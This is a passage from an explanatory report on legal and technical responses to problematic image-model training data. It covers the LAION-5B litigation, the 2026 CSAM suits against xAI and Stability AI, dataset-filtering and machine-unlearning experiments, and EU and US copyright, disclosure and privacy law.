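In each of these cases, the FTC could identify a company, the data it had obtained unfairly, and the models it had built with that data. All the companies had collected the data from their own customers or visitors. None of the orders dealt with a model trained on pictures from the open web, by owners who had made no promises to the people pictured.

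An order of this kind also works best on a model a company keeps on its own computers. If the FTC had ordered Runway to destroy Stable Diffusion 1.5, Runway would have had to do roughly what it did in August 2024, and the copies would still exist. Regulators would also need to act against the platforms that host copies, and even then could not remove a model from someone's home computer.

### Suits under Illinois law

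Illinois gives individuals a stronger claim. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry, and lets people sue for at least $1,000 if it doesn't. Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, used this law to sue companies that had made or obtained IBM's Diversity in Faces, a dataset that includes measurements of people's faces.

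In September 2020 a federal judge in Chicago let most of the case against IBM go ahead, without deciding whether IBM had broken the law. In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon in the cases against them, because people working for the companies had downloaded and examined the dataset outside Illinois and the law applies only to conduct mainly within the state. Microsoft said it had found the dataset unsuitable and had not used it in its products.

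These rulings make the law hard to use against people who merely download a dataset. The person pictured may live in Illinois while the dataset's maker, the server and the user are all elsewhere. Plaintiffs also have to know who downloaded the dataset, and most companies do not announce that they have.

People in Illinois and elsewhere had more success with Clearview AI, which built a search engine from billions of faces on the web. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a class action settlement that gives them a share worth 23% of the company, about $52 million at the time. Their compensation therefore depends on the success of a business they objected to. The settlement did not require Clearview to delete its database or its face recognition model.

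### The 2026 suits over abusive images

A current case in California connects training data with harm to specific people. Three plaintiffs from Tennessee filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, on 16 March. They allege that someone used AI to turn real photographs of them as minors into CSAM. On 7 July they added two more plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI.

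The new claims against Stability AI concern an app on the Tennessee perpetrator's phone. According to the amended complaint, the app relied on the company's image generators. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, alleges that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM and later removed stronger restrictions because users disliked them. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports the more specific allegation that the company knew about the illegal training data when it released the first Stable Diffusion.

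The dates make that allegation hard to prove. Stability AI released the model in August 2022, and Stanford did not publish its findings until December 2023. There had been warnings, including the LAION engineer's remark in 2021 that nobody could guarantee the dataset was free of illegal images, but a warning about the risk does not prove that the company knew the images were there. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about what the company did later, after it had shown with version 2 that it could filter sexual content more strictly.

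They also have to connect the training data with their own injury. The perpetrators started from photographs of the plaintiffs, which a model can alter without having been trained on abuse images. And if the app used a later model, the contents of the original LAION-5B may have little to do with the case. The claim about missing safeguards avoids both problems.

Stability AI told the US broadcaster NPR that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong" and that it has robust safeguards. After the July amendment, the case was still at an early stage. The plaintiffs had not yet had to prove their allegations, and the two nationwide classes they want to represent were only proposed. They want money and better safeguards. A court could order Stability AI to change its future models, but copies of Stable Diffusion's open weights would remain on other people's computers.

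According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the plaintiff in another suit, filed in August 2026, alleges that xAI knowingly lets its chatbot Grok create sexual images of people without their consent, including CSAM, and then trains Grok on them. This case is also a proposed class action in a California federal court, and its claims are still only allegations. Because Grok itself allegedly produced the images, outside auditors have no table of links to search, as they did with a public dataset like LAION-5B. The plaintiff would probably have to get the evidence from xAI through the court.

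## Experiments on cleaning data and removing its influence

The people suing Stability AI would have a stronger case if they could show how abuse images in the training data changed the company's models. The natural way to measure this is to train two models that differ only in their data and compare them. Nobody can legally do this with abuse images, but researchers have done it with other changes, such as enlarging or filtering a dataset.

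### A smaller and a larger LAION dataset

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained on LAION-2B-en classify people in more racist ways than models trained on LAION-400M. Audits of the captions had already found slightly more hateful text in the larger dataset. The study tested 14 OpenCLIP models, but only three of the designs had a version trained on each dataset. The two smaller ones, ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32, have about 150 million parameters each, and ViT-L-14 has 428 million.

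The test pictures came from the Chicago Face Database and showed 597 people who had consented, been paid and identified their own race and gender from a list. All of them wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. The model compared each face with eight sentences of the form "A photo of a criminal", each with a different label. The team added the label "human being" and took the other seven from OpenAI's test of CLIP: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

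If *c*ⱼ is the cosine similarity between the face and sentence *j*, that label's score is:

score = exp(100 × *c*ⱼ) / Σ exp(100 × *c*ᵢ)

The eight scores add up to 1, and the label with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The factor of 100 magnifies small differences, so a label whose similarity is 0.02 higher than another's gets more than seven times the other's score.

The table shows the percentage of faces that each model classified as "criminal", first for the version trained on LAION-400M and then for the one trained on LAION-2B-en.

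| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89 → 49 | 99 → 80 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 84 → 38 | 98 → 51 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 63 → 27 | 89 → 33 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 42 → 10 | 89 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 44 → 33 | 81 → 8 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 21 → 14 | 16 → 1 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 13 → 21 | 9 → 1 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 7 → 2 | 11 → 0 | 0 → 7 |

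In the largest model, the share rose by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. The paper's summary gives these figures as percentages, but the relative increases are much larger. In the two smaller models, the share fell for every group except White women in ViT-B-16. Only the largest model, then, was more likely to classify people of colour as criminals when trained on the larger dataset, although Mozilla Foundation's announcement of the study, *Scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024), states this of models in general.

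Even in ViT-L-14, the labels for Black men mostly changed from one insult to another, with "suspicious person" falling by about as much as "criminal" rose. The share classified as "human being" hardly changed for Black men, but it fell by 56 percentage points for White women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women.

The gap between groups is better evidence of racial bias than the totals. In ViT-B-32, "criminal" became less common for both Black and White men, but the gap between them grew from 10 points to 46. Another chart in the paper implies a smaller increase, perhaps because it compares different versions of the model. The gap also grew in ViT-L-14, from 4 points to 16, but shrank slightly in ViT-B-16, from 26 to 23.

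The models differed in more than dataset size. Judging by their names in OpenCLIP, the LAION-400M versions processed about 13 billion examples, or about 32 passes through their data, while the LAION-2B-en version of ViT-L-14 processed 32 billion. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the number of passes and other training settings probably influenced the results, and that different labels or wording could easily reverse them. The models also had to choose from a list whose only respectful description was "human being". The results show that these models associate Black and Latino men with crime more than they do White men, but are weak evidence that dataset size is the cause.

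Other comparisons also found more bias in models trained on more data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a comparison in which OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B had twice the gender skew of those trained on LAION-400M, and significantly more racial skew. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* reports that only models trained on the largest dataset judged people's trustworthiness or sexuality from their faces much as humans do. But, as in the caption audits, LAION's two datasets differed in more than size. Training a model on 400 million pairs drawn at random from LAION-2B-en, with the same settings as before, would separate the effect of size from that of content.

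### How filtering DALL·E 2's data removed women

OpenAI ran a more closely controlled comparison in 2022, while preparing the image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company wanted to remove violent and sexual images from a training set of hundreds of millions. It trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of each kind and improved them by having people label the difficult cases. It set the classifiers to remove too much rather than too little, because training a model on something later is easier than removing what it has already learned. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless.

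To test the filter, OpenAI trained GLIDE, an earlier image generator, twice with the same settings, once on the full data and once on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, but when prompted with "a ceo", it produced almost only men. The unfiltered version had also favoured men, though less strongly.

The captions pointed to a likely reason, since filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested two causes for this gap: the web may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers the next version of the model, also mentions both.

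OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filter had made scarcer. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and calculated:

weight = *P*(unfiltered | picture) / *P*(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts four times in training. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple because a very accurate one would have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of pictures the filter had made less common.

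With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI reports that the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on its earlier examples. But the caption count is only a rough measure of what the model draws. Restoring the original proportions also restores the original bias towards male chief executives.

OpenAI tested the removal of near-duplicates in the same way. It grouped similar pictures and deleted all but one from each group, which removed almost a quarter of the data. People slightly preferred pictures from the model trained on the remaining data. A model trained before the deletion had reproduced its training pictures for a few hundred of 50,000 prompts, and OpenAI found no such case afterwards. However, it seems to have generated only one picture per prompt, while Carlini's team tried each caption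 500 times, so OpenAI could have missed pictures that a model reproduces only occasionally.

Blurring faces can also leave demographic information in the pictures. *DataComp* reports that models trained on CommonPool's blurred pictures could still classify people's race, gender and age better than chance. The models may have learned from faces that the blurring tool missed, from skin colour or from the rest of the picture.

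### Filtering out children

An image generator can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about naked adults, so child-safety organisations recommend removing all pictures of children, not just known CSAM, from datasets that contain adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow such recommendations. In December 2025, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues published what they describe as the first test of this defence, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.

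They used a picture of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse images. Glasses change how a child looks, and a model can learn about children and glasses separately. If removing children from the data works as a defence, a model trained on the rest should have great difficulty producing such a picture.

The team first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children automatically. The best combined a model that answers questions about pictures with a search of the captions for 556 words connected with children. It found 93.9% of the children in a test set of 10,000 pictures, compared with 75.3% for the best method in Kireev and colleagues' earlier study, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

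The number of children's pictures that a filter leaves behind is:

remaining = *N* × *c* × (1 − *d*)

Here *N* is the number of pictures, *c* is the share that show children, and *d* is the share of those that the filter detects. If 7% of the 2.32 billion pictures in LAION-2B-en show children, as in the Google dataset that supplied the test set, even this detector would miss about 10 million of them.

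The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion models from scratch on two smaller datasets, Google's CC3M (2.3 million pictures) and LAION-Face (34 million pictures with faces). For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on the filtered ones, with the same settings, starting values and order of pictures. The filter removed about 27% of each dataset. The team estimated that about 10,000 pictures of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. Human raters judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

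Filtering made such pictures harder to produce, but Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters offer only limited protection for models that a company keeps on its own servers and none for models that anyone can download. They warn that even a perfect filter might not protect a downloadable model.

Filtering also had side effects. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in that dataset included children. Both filtered models drew older women when asked for a "mother". A filter with fewer false alarms removed some of these effects but caused others.

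Glasses are much simpler to add than sexual conduct, as the researchers acknowledge, so the results don't measure exactly how well filtering prevents CSAM. The datasets were also far smaller than those behind commercial generators. The researchers expect filtering to protect less in larger datasets, because the same detector would miss more images of children.

### Removing data from a trained model

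Developers who learn of a problem after training can't simply delete a picture from the model, because the picture's effect is spread across the model's parameters. Machine unlearning researchers look for ways to undo that effect. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data, from suppression, which makes unwanted outputs less likely. Blocking certain pictures with a filter before a user sees them is suppression, and it leaves the model unchanged.

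The surest way to remove the data's influence is to train a new model from scratch without it. An inspector can check this from the training records, since a picture that was never in the training data cannot have influenced the model. But retraining a large model is often too expensive. Some methods reduce the cost by training parts of a model on separate portions of the data, so the developer retrains only the parts that used the deleted picture. This gives the same guarantee, but the developer has to plan for it before training, so it can't help with existing models such as Stable Diffusion.

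Even retraining a model doesn't guarantee that certain outputs will disappear. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw him because some personal photographs in its training data show him.

Approximate unlearning is cheaper. The developer keeps the existing model and changes it with a short period of extra training. Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, developed a method of this kind for single pictures. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise that its developers have added to a picture. If *E* is the average error of these predictions, the extra training tries to minimise:

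loss = [*n* / (*n* − *k*)] × *E*(all pictures) − (1 + *s*) × [*k* / (*n* − *k*)] × *E*(deleted pictures)

Here *n* is the number of training pictures and *k* the number to delete. When *s* is 0, the loss is the average error on the remaining pictures, so training preserves what the model has learned about them. A larger *s* also trains the model to do worse on the deleted pictures. The team's method, SISS, estimates both terms at once, which halves the number of times the model has to run.

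Alberti and colleagues tested it on a model trained on 30,000 celebrity portraits, trying to remove six faces one at a time. They added noise to each face, had the model remove the noise, and measured how closely the result resembled the original. They also measured the general quality of the model's pictures with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score for which lower is better.

| Model | Similarity to the deleted face | Quality score (lower is better) |
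|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 30.3 |
| Trained further on the other faces only | 0.87 | 19.6 |
| Trained only to do worse on the deleted face | 0.02 | 334.3 |
| SISS | 0.36 | 25.1 |

Further training on the other faces removed nothing, and training only against the deleted face ruined the model. SISS cut the similarity by more than half without reducing quality. These figures don't include a model retrained without the face, so it's unclear how close 0.36 is to complete removal. Even a model never trained on the person's face might restore a blurred portrait to a fairly similar face.

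The method stopped Stable Diffusion from reproducing memorised pictures for nearly 90% of the prompts the team tried. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a better balance between forgetting and quality with a method that steers the model towards the pictures most similar to the deleted one.

These tests measure what a model produces, which is weaker evidence than a record of its training data. A picture that no longer appears for the tested prompts might still appear for others. Bogen and colleagues also note that a model can sometimes reconstruct deleted information from similar data and details in a user's prompt. Approximate unlearning may be good enough to stop a model from reproducing a company's logo, but a 10% failure rate would be hard to accept for a patient's photographs.

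### Leaving out one picture or one artist

In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published a way to remove training pictures from a model exactly, without retraining it. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) uses this method to test how much a generated picture depends on any single training picture, person or artist. They found that leaving one of these out usually changed the generated picture less in models trained on more data.

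They built each generator from several smaller diffusion models trained on different but overlapping parts of the data. The system generates a picture by averaging the smaller models' predictions. To remove a training picture's influence, the researchers switch off every smaller model trained on it.

Suppose there are four small models and six training pictures, and each picture goes to a different pair of models:

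| Picture | Small models trained on it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 |

Switching off models 1 and 2 removes picture A completely. Models 3 and 4 remain, and together they were trained on all the other pictures. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of models. With 20 small models, ten of them trained on each picture, the method can handle 184,756 pictures, more than the largest dataset in the study.

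Dai and Gifford generated a picture with the full system, then generated it again with each training picture left out in turn, keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same. They recorded the largest change:

radius = max *d*(*y*, *y*ᵢ)

Here *y* is the original output, *y*ᵢ is the output without item *i*, and *d* is the distance between them. A small radius means no single item made much difference. For some of the systems, an item was the set of all pictures of one person or all works by one artist.

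Researchers trained 24 systems on between 256 and 162,770 pictures from seven public datasets. The average radius shrank as the datasets grew, whether they compared the pixels or used OpenCLIP to compare the content. A system trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match in the data was a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Leaving all of Jones's work out of the training data hardly changed the picture. When a system trained on only 1,336 artworks produced a picture close to a painting by Robert Campin, leaving out Campin's work changed the picture considerably.

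The researchers checked that their unusual design had not caused the pattern. They trained 1,282 ordinary models on small sets of handwritten digits, nearly all of them with one picture left out, and again found smaller changes with more data. The pattern also held when they left out the same proportion of the data each time, so it isn't only because one picture is a smaller share of a larger dataset.

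In *When AI art has no author*, MIT's announcement of the work on WebWire, Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece didn't affect it. This claim is too strong when several pictures have the same effect. If a dataset contains two copies of a photograph, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model would not have produced the output without at least one of them. The same applies to a thousand artists who paint in a similar style. Dai and Gifford suggest that this redundancy explains their result, and they limit their claim to removing one item at a time. *GUDA* describes a method for estimating the influence of whole groups of pictures instead.

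The largest dataset in the study is also about 36,000 times smaller than LAION-5B. Given the trend, most individual pictures probably matter even less at LAION-5B's size, but there are exceptions, such as the memorised photographs that Carlini's team recovered.

Given these results, LAION's removal of 2,236 entries that matched lists of known abuse images would probably leave a generator trained on the dataset with almost the same abilities. Changing those abilities would require removing far more data. Even Creţu and colleagues' filters, which removed more than a quarter of the training data, gave only partial protection.

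Removing those few entries can still matter a great deal to the people in the pictures. New users of the dataset no longer download the images, and a model trained on the repaired version is less likely to memorise them. Deleting so little reduces a model's performance by almost nothing, so lost quality is a poor reason for a developer to refuse. But because the model's behaviour would hardly change, an auditor usually couldn't tell from its outputs whether the developer had deleted the pictures, and would need to see the training records.

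## What the law now requires of those who build and use training data

The law regulates training data through copyright, disclosure rules, privacy law and the criminal law on child abuse images, but it gives outsiders no general right to see a developer's training records. The only court case about LAION-5B itself is a copyright case.

### Kneschke v. LAION

In April 2023 Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found "heaps" of his photographs in one of LAION's datasets, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). He asked LAION to remove them, and LAION replied that it held no copies, only a database of links to pictures on the public web.

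That was true of the published table, but LAION had downloaded each picture once to compare it with its alt text, and Kneschke sued over that download. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a reprint of a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, LAION's program fetched the preview image of one of his photographs from a stock agency's website in the second half of 2021. The site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke wants an injunction against the copying.

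LAION relies on two exceptions in German copyright law that implement a 2019 EU directive. Both permit copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of one or more digital works to obtain information, for example about patterns or correlations. Under Section 44b, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rights holder has opted out, and an opt-out for works on the web must be machine-readable. Under Section 60d, research organisations with non-commercial purposes may copy works for scientific research, and rights holders can't opt out.

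The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It relied on the research exception and left open whether Section 44b also applied, although it suggested in passing that an opt-out in ordinary language might be machine-readable. The Hamburg appeal court upheld the result on 10 December 2025 and held that both the research exception and Section 44b protected LAION, according to its press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025).

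The appeal court accepted that LAION had copied the photograph without permission. It treated LAION's comparison of the picture with its caption as data mining, because whether the two match is a piece of information. The court therefore did not have to decide whether training an image generator also counts as data mining.

The court treated the agency's opt-out as Kneschke's own, since he sold his pictures through the agency, but found that it was not machine-readable. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), a machine had to be able to interpret the text automatically, not just capture it, and Kneschke could not prove that this was possible in 2021. A language model can now read a website's terms at very little cost, so a court that applied the same test to a crawl from 2026 might well decide the other way. A signal that crawlers already recognise, such as a robots.txt file, is still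 the safer way to object.

Kneschke struggled to challenge LAION's reliance on the research exception because LAION gives its dataset away. The court classed building the dataset as applied research, and commercial companies' use of it made no difference because no private company had a decisive influence over LAION. A non-profit can therefore ignore opt-outs when it builds a link table, even if companies will use it. However, the exception doesn't cover those companies. They have to download the pictures again to train on them, and for those copies they would need Section 44b, under which opt-outs apply.

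The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so only the exceptions remain in dispute, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. The German statute supports LAION, since it refers to "one or more" works. The EU directive it implements refers only to "text and data in digital form", without giving a number.

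Koch said that if the directive left questions open, his court would have to refer them to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the German court as "poised" to do so. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision, though in September the court had said only that it would announce a date later. The court could give a final judgment or refer the case to Luxembourg. A referral would probably add more than a year.

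Either way, the decision will be narrow. Koch stressed that the case is only about making the dataset, regardless of whether anyone later trained a model on it. The case also concerns only the photographer's rights, so a person in one of Kneschke's pictures would gain nothing if he won, unless LAION removed the picture as a result.

### Whether a trained model is a copy

In England, the stock photo agency Getty Images tried to establish that the Stable Diffusion model itself infringes copyright. It sued Stability AI in January 2023, alleging that the company had used millions of Getty's pictures to train the model, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette.

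The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing goods that someone else may have made. Getty had to prove that someone had imported Stable Diffusion into the UK or dealt in it there, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability AI knew this or had reason to believe it (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

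Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. She held that the model does not store any of the copyright works and that its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are not an infringing copy. The first finding fairly describes how Stable Diffusion treats most of its training pictures, but it is too broad to cover all of them, because Carlini's team had recovered 109 almost exactly.

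In December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". English law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argues that a model can meet this test even if it contains no copy, because training it involved copying. If Getty wins, a company could no longer avoid liability by training a model abroad and then bringing it into the UK. The *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd* entry in Hogan Lovells' case tracker lists the appeal as pending.

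A court in Munich took a different view of memorised works a week after the Getty judgment. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the summary in Bavaria's official legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the court held that a model that has memorised a text contains a reproduction of it, even if the text is spread across the model's parameters and can't be identified as a separate file. The court also held that Section 44b covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not those made during training.

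The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. It prohibited the company from copying six pieces of music, one of them only in part, to train a model in the United States, and from storing them in Germany as model parameters. Each breach can cost up to €250,000, according to the order in Gesetze Bayern (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect version of a work. They applied US law to the training in the United States. The law firm SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) explains that they did not accept that this training was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

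These rulings would help few photographers. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a model contains a copy only of what it has memorised. Lyrics of famous songs appear on many websites, which makes them easier to memorise, while most photographs in LAION-5B have few duplicates. Someone whose picture Stable Diffusion can reproduce might win in Munich, but the owners of the other pictures would still have to base their claims on the copying that took place during training.

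The Court of Justice of the European Union has yet to rule on any of this. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions guide the court but don't bind it, addressed training on 3 November 2026 in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He answers them anyway, in part provisionally. In his view, training involves reproducing protected works. On whether the data-mining exception covers those reproductions, he finds no unreasonable harm to rights holders that would require reading the exception differently. This seems more favourable to developers than the Munich judgments, but the court could follow his advice and leave the question for another case.

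### What developers have to publish

Copyright cases depend on knowing what a developer copied, and the EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish part of that information. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content, using a European Commission template. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to do this for earlier models. The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

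Under the Commission's guidelines, an image generator counts as a general-purpose model if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably fell slightly below this, judging by the 150,000 hours of chip time listed on its model card, but current commercial generators are likely to be well above it. Releasing a model openly does not exempt its developer from publishing the training-data summary. The duty applies only to the model's provider, so an organisation that only publishes a dataset, as LAION did with LAION-5B, doesn't have to publish a summary.

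California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use. The two laws ask for different things:

| Subject | EU summary | California documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content; fewer for small companies | No separate list |
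| Amount of data | A broad range for each type, such as text or images | A general range or estimate |
| Copyright | Measures to respect opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected works, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
| Personal data | Whether the developer used data from its own users | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Illegal content | Measures to avoid or remove it | No specific question, only whether the developer cleaned the data |

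In the EU template, a public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. A developer who trained mainly on LAION-5B would therefore have to name it. Such a disclosure would have shown which LAION data, if any, Midjourney used, which outsiders still cannot establish. After Stanford's report, the public would also have known which companies needed to check their models.

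The summary would not have revealed what was wrong with the data. LAION had filters for illegal content, and a developer could have described them truthfully without knowing that they had missed more than 1,000 links to known or likely CSAM. The slurs in Tiny Images were in its list of nouns, which neither law requires a developer to publish. The preschool in Perth and the websites with patients' photographs might well fall outside the top 10% of scraped domains. Even if they were included, a parent could not tell from a domain name that their child's picture was in the training data.

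Derived datasets are a further difficulty, since a developer could list MS1MV3 without mentioning its source, MS-Celeb-1M. Public summaries help an auditor decide what to examine, but the auditor still needs access to the data.

California's question about personal information is less useful for this purpose than it sounds, because the law borrows its definition from the state's main privacy statute. That definition excludes "publicly available" information, including information that a business reasonably believes a person lawfully made available to the public. A company that trained on thousands of résumés that job seekers had posted online could therefore answer that its datasets contain no personal information, which would be legally defensible but would mislead most readers.

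Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to give up trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. The trade secret argument would be stronger if the law required a detailed list of sources, which could let competitors copy a training set. AB 2013 requires only general descriptions, and knowing that a company cleaned its data, for example, has almost no commercial value.

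A second California bill, AB 412, would give copyright owners a more specific right. As introduced in 2025 by state Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, it would require developers to record the copyrighted works they train on and to answer owners who ask about their own works. The Assembly passed a version that year, and the Senate then postponed it until 2026.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the cost would fall hardest on small developers, who cannot afford to trace the ownership of millions of works. No complete register exists, because copyright in the United States arises without registration. The Copyright Office's public catalogue lists titles and owners but doesn't include searchable copies of pictures. Industry groups also argued that states can't add duties because copyright is a matter for federal law.

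The first objection is a convincing argument against requiring developers to identify every owner in advance. It is a weaker argument against requiring them to answer owners' questions, because an owner who asks can supply the picture or its web address. Exposing.ai offered Flickr users a similar search across several face datasets, and a developer with a link table could search it the same way. But the bill would give the right to an answer to copyright owners, so Lapine, whose doctor may have owned the copyright in her medical photographs, might not have had it.

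### Personal data from the public web

European privacy law protects the people in the pictures whether or not they own the copyright. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, even if that information is public. Anyone who collects it needs a legal basis. Those who scrape data usually claim "legitimate interests", which requires them to have a lawful purpose, to need the data for it, and to show that the person's interests do not outweigh it.

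This law applies to LAION even if, as it argues, it merely indexes the internet. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled in the *Google Spain* case that a search engine operator is responsible for the personal data in its results and may have to remove a link even when the page behind it is lawful. A row in LAION's table can itself contain personal data, like the caption that gave two boys' full names, ages and preschool. LAION first told Lapine that the website was responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the *Google Spain* ruling.

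The GDPR also requires organisations to notify people whose data they obtained from another source, unless this would take disproportionate effort. LAION could plausibly invoke this exception, since it had no contact details for most of the people in its 5.85 billion entries. An organisation that relies on it must still protect people in other ways, for example by publishing the notice. Stricter conditions apply to data about health, religion or sexual orientation. One way to meet them is to show that the person manifestly made the data public, which fits a résumé someone posted on purpose but not a patient's photograph taken from a doctor's files.

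National authorities disagree about how much scraping these rules permit. The Dutch data protection authority said in 2024 that scraping by private organisations is almost always unlawful. The French authority accepted in 2025 that developers can rely on legitimate interests if they take precautions, such as excluding sensitive websites and respecting technical signals against scraping. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, which would move the law closer to the French position.

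Since February 2025, a separate rule in the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras. The ban is plainly aimed at companies like Clearview AI. It is less certain whether it would have covered MS-Celeb-1M, because Microsoft searched for named people and presented the result as research data. The ban would not have affected LAION-5B, because the Commission's guidelines exclude systems that collect faces only to train a generator of fictitious people.

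The United States has no comparable federal law. About twenty states have general privacy laws, and all exempt publicly available information in some form. Virginia's exemption, for example, covers information that a business reasonably believes a person, or someone the person told, has lawfully made public, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. It would probably cover most of CommonPool's résumés and many of the family photographs that Human Rights Watch found. An unlisted video is a less clear case, because the uploader limited its audience but did not set a password.

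These exemptions suit newspapers and public records better than web-scale datasets, because a business that never looks at the pictures can hardly have formed a reasonable belief about each one. A court could hold that the exemption does not cover those pictures. Even then, most state laws apply only to businesses above a certain size, and many exempt non-profits and universities, which built several of the datasets. Illinois's biometric law, under which people sued IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, is stronger but covers only scans of faces and other body measurements.

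In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, also adopted an opinion on what happens to a model whose developer broke the law in training it. The Irish regulator had requested the opinion. The answer depends first on whether the model still contains personal data. A developer can treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining anyone's personal data from it is insignificant, whether by attacking the model or by using it normally.

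Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued a few months earlier that large language models do not store personal data. The Board did not accept such a general rule and left regulators to judge each model. Carlini's team recovered photographs of people from Stable Diffusion, which is evidence that the model is not anonymous.

The consequences depend on who uses the model and what it contains:

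| Situation | Consequence under the Board's opinion |
|---|---|
| The developer keeps using a model that contains personal data | The unlawful training may make the later use unlawful too |
| Another company uses such a model | It should have checked whether the developer trained the model lawfully |
| The developer has made the model truly anonymous | The GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, though the developer can still face penalties for the training |

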